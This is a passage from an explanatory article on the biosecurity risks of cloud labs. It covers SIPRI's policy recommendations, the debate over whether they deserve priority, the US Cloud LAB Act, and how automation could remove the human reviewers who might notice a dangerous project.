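3. Make customer screening fair and widespread, and DNA screening universal.
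4. Protect robotic equipment with hardware and cybersecurity measures.
5. Keep secure records of what labs make and where materials come from.

The first of these comes closest to reviewing complete protocols but is the least developed. Other participants suggested a certificate for companies that meet security guidelines. Rob Carlson of Planetary Technologies warned that earlier guidelines on DNA screening had led to a tier of mostly foreign suppliers serving customers who wanted to avoid the guidelines. A voluntary standard for cloud labs could have the same effect, which is a reason to agree on one internationally.

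SIPRI addresses its recommendations to governments. Brockmann and colleagues want the EU to assess the risks of cloud labs, survey the providers in its member states and publish clearer guidance on data exports, with examples familiar to biotechnology companies. They ask the Australia Group to settle how licensing applies to each exchange between lab and customer, consider whether its control lists need new entries for automated labs, and discuss security standards for the labs.

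They mainly recommend outreach, with officials approaching providers early to explain the rules. American cloud labs have said that working with the authorities helped them improve their vetting. A provider that has heard the rules explained also can't later plead ignorance of them. These steps are sensible, but they would mostly help willing companies comply, and the provider would still decide whether to run an unusual experiment.

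### Is this the right place to spend effort?

Some biosecurity researchers think the alarm about cloud labs is excessive. Few cloud labs take outside customers, and new customers must discuss their work with staff before anything runs. Contract research organisations can do a wider range of unusual work by hand but have received less attention. These researchers also argue that exaggerated warnings could waste scarce effort and alienate scientists whose help is needed for biosecurity.

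Much of SIPRI's own analysis supports them. Brockmann and colleagues expect any misuse to be confined to development and testing, because a cloud lab could hardly produce a weapon on a military scale without somebody noticing. They add that customers still need laboratory experience and that cloud labs cannot yet perform some techniques.

Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, so they have an interest in describing gaps it could fill. But if they are right, moving even a few people from DNA security to cloud labs would be a mistake.

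The objection is right about priorities, but it isn't a reason to skip easy precautions. A handful of companies can agree on a standard far more easily than a hundred could. Governments are also slow. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy will take almost another year to come fully into effect. The new programme from Monrad and colleagues is a reasonable compromise. It will begin with contract research organisations and automated labs together, along with materials such as live pathogens. Many of the checks on customers and projects would suit both kinds of lab.

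### The Cloud LAB Act

Researchers disagree about how much to worry about these labs, but some members of Congress want more of them. The Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (S. 2676 in the Senate and H.R. 7801 in the House) would have the National Science Foundation set up a national network, mainly to give researchers access to automated equipment and to produce biological data for training AI models.

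The foundation would have one year to write a plan, two years to set up the network with at least two new labs, and four years to add at least three more. This timetable is from *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act (Cloud LAB Act)*, a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress.

Senators Andy Kim and Todd Young and Representatives Ro Khanna and Jay Obernolte, two Democrats and two Republicans, had introduced the bills by March 2026. Neither chamber appears to have passed its version. The foundation has started a network of programmable labs without the Act, and the network includes Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry.

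The only security measure in the commission's summary is a requirement for cybersecurity plans. These would help keep out intruders but wouldn't stop an authorised customer with a harmful project. The summary doesn't mention screening customers or protocols, though the bill's full text may. The foundation could fairly easily require such screening as a condition of each award of public money, much as the DNA policy does for federal grants.

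### What happens as labs need fewer people?

Replacing operators with robots would remove people who might notice something wrong. In the earlier illustration, there was a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 people would report a suspicious project. If automation cut the 20 to five, each still with a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, that figure would rise to

$$0.95^{5} \approx 77\%.$$

The loss may be smaller than it seems, because few of Emerald's operators, who need no scientific training, could be expected to recognise a dangerous experiment from the bottles they carry. The scientists and engineers who help a customer set up a new protocol are much better placed to do so, because they know what the customer wants and can ask why.

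Better software threatens this second check more than better robots do. If a program can turn a request into a working protocol within minutes, a customer, or an AI system acting for one, may never need to speak to anyone at the lab.

Automation would also affect how export controls apply and are enforced. Staff who help design an experiment may be giving technical assistance that needs an export licence, but Brockmann and colleagues find that a purely automated service doesn't fit the definition of technical assistance well. In many countries, prosecutors also have to prove that an exporter intended to break the rules, which is harder when no person at the lab took part in the decision. But an automated lab records every action, so investigators would have far better evidence than a human witness could give. Those records mainly help after the experiment, unless somebody reviews them while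 it is running.

A lab could keep a human check by having a scientist approve every new protocol before its first run. An hour of review adds little to 40 hours of preparation by an engineer. But if software cuts the preparation to one hour, the review doubles the set-up time, and the robot in the earlier break-even example needs eight runs to break even instead of four. As the rest of the set-up gets faster, dropping the review saves a provider a larger share of the total time, and at present a provider could generally drop it without breaking any law.
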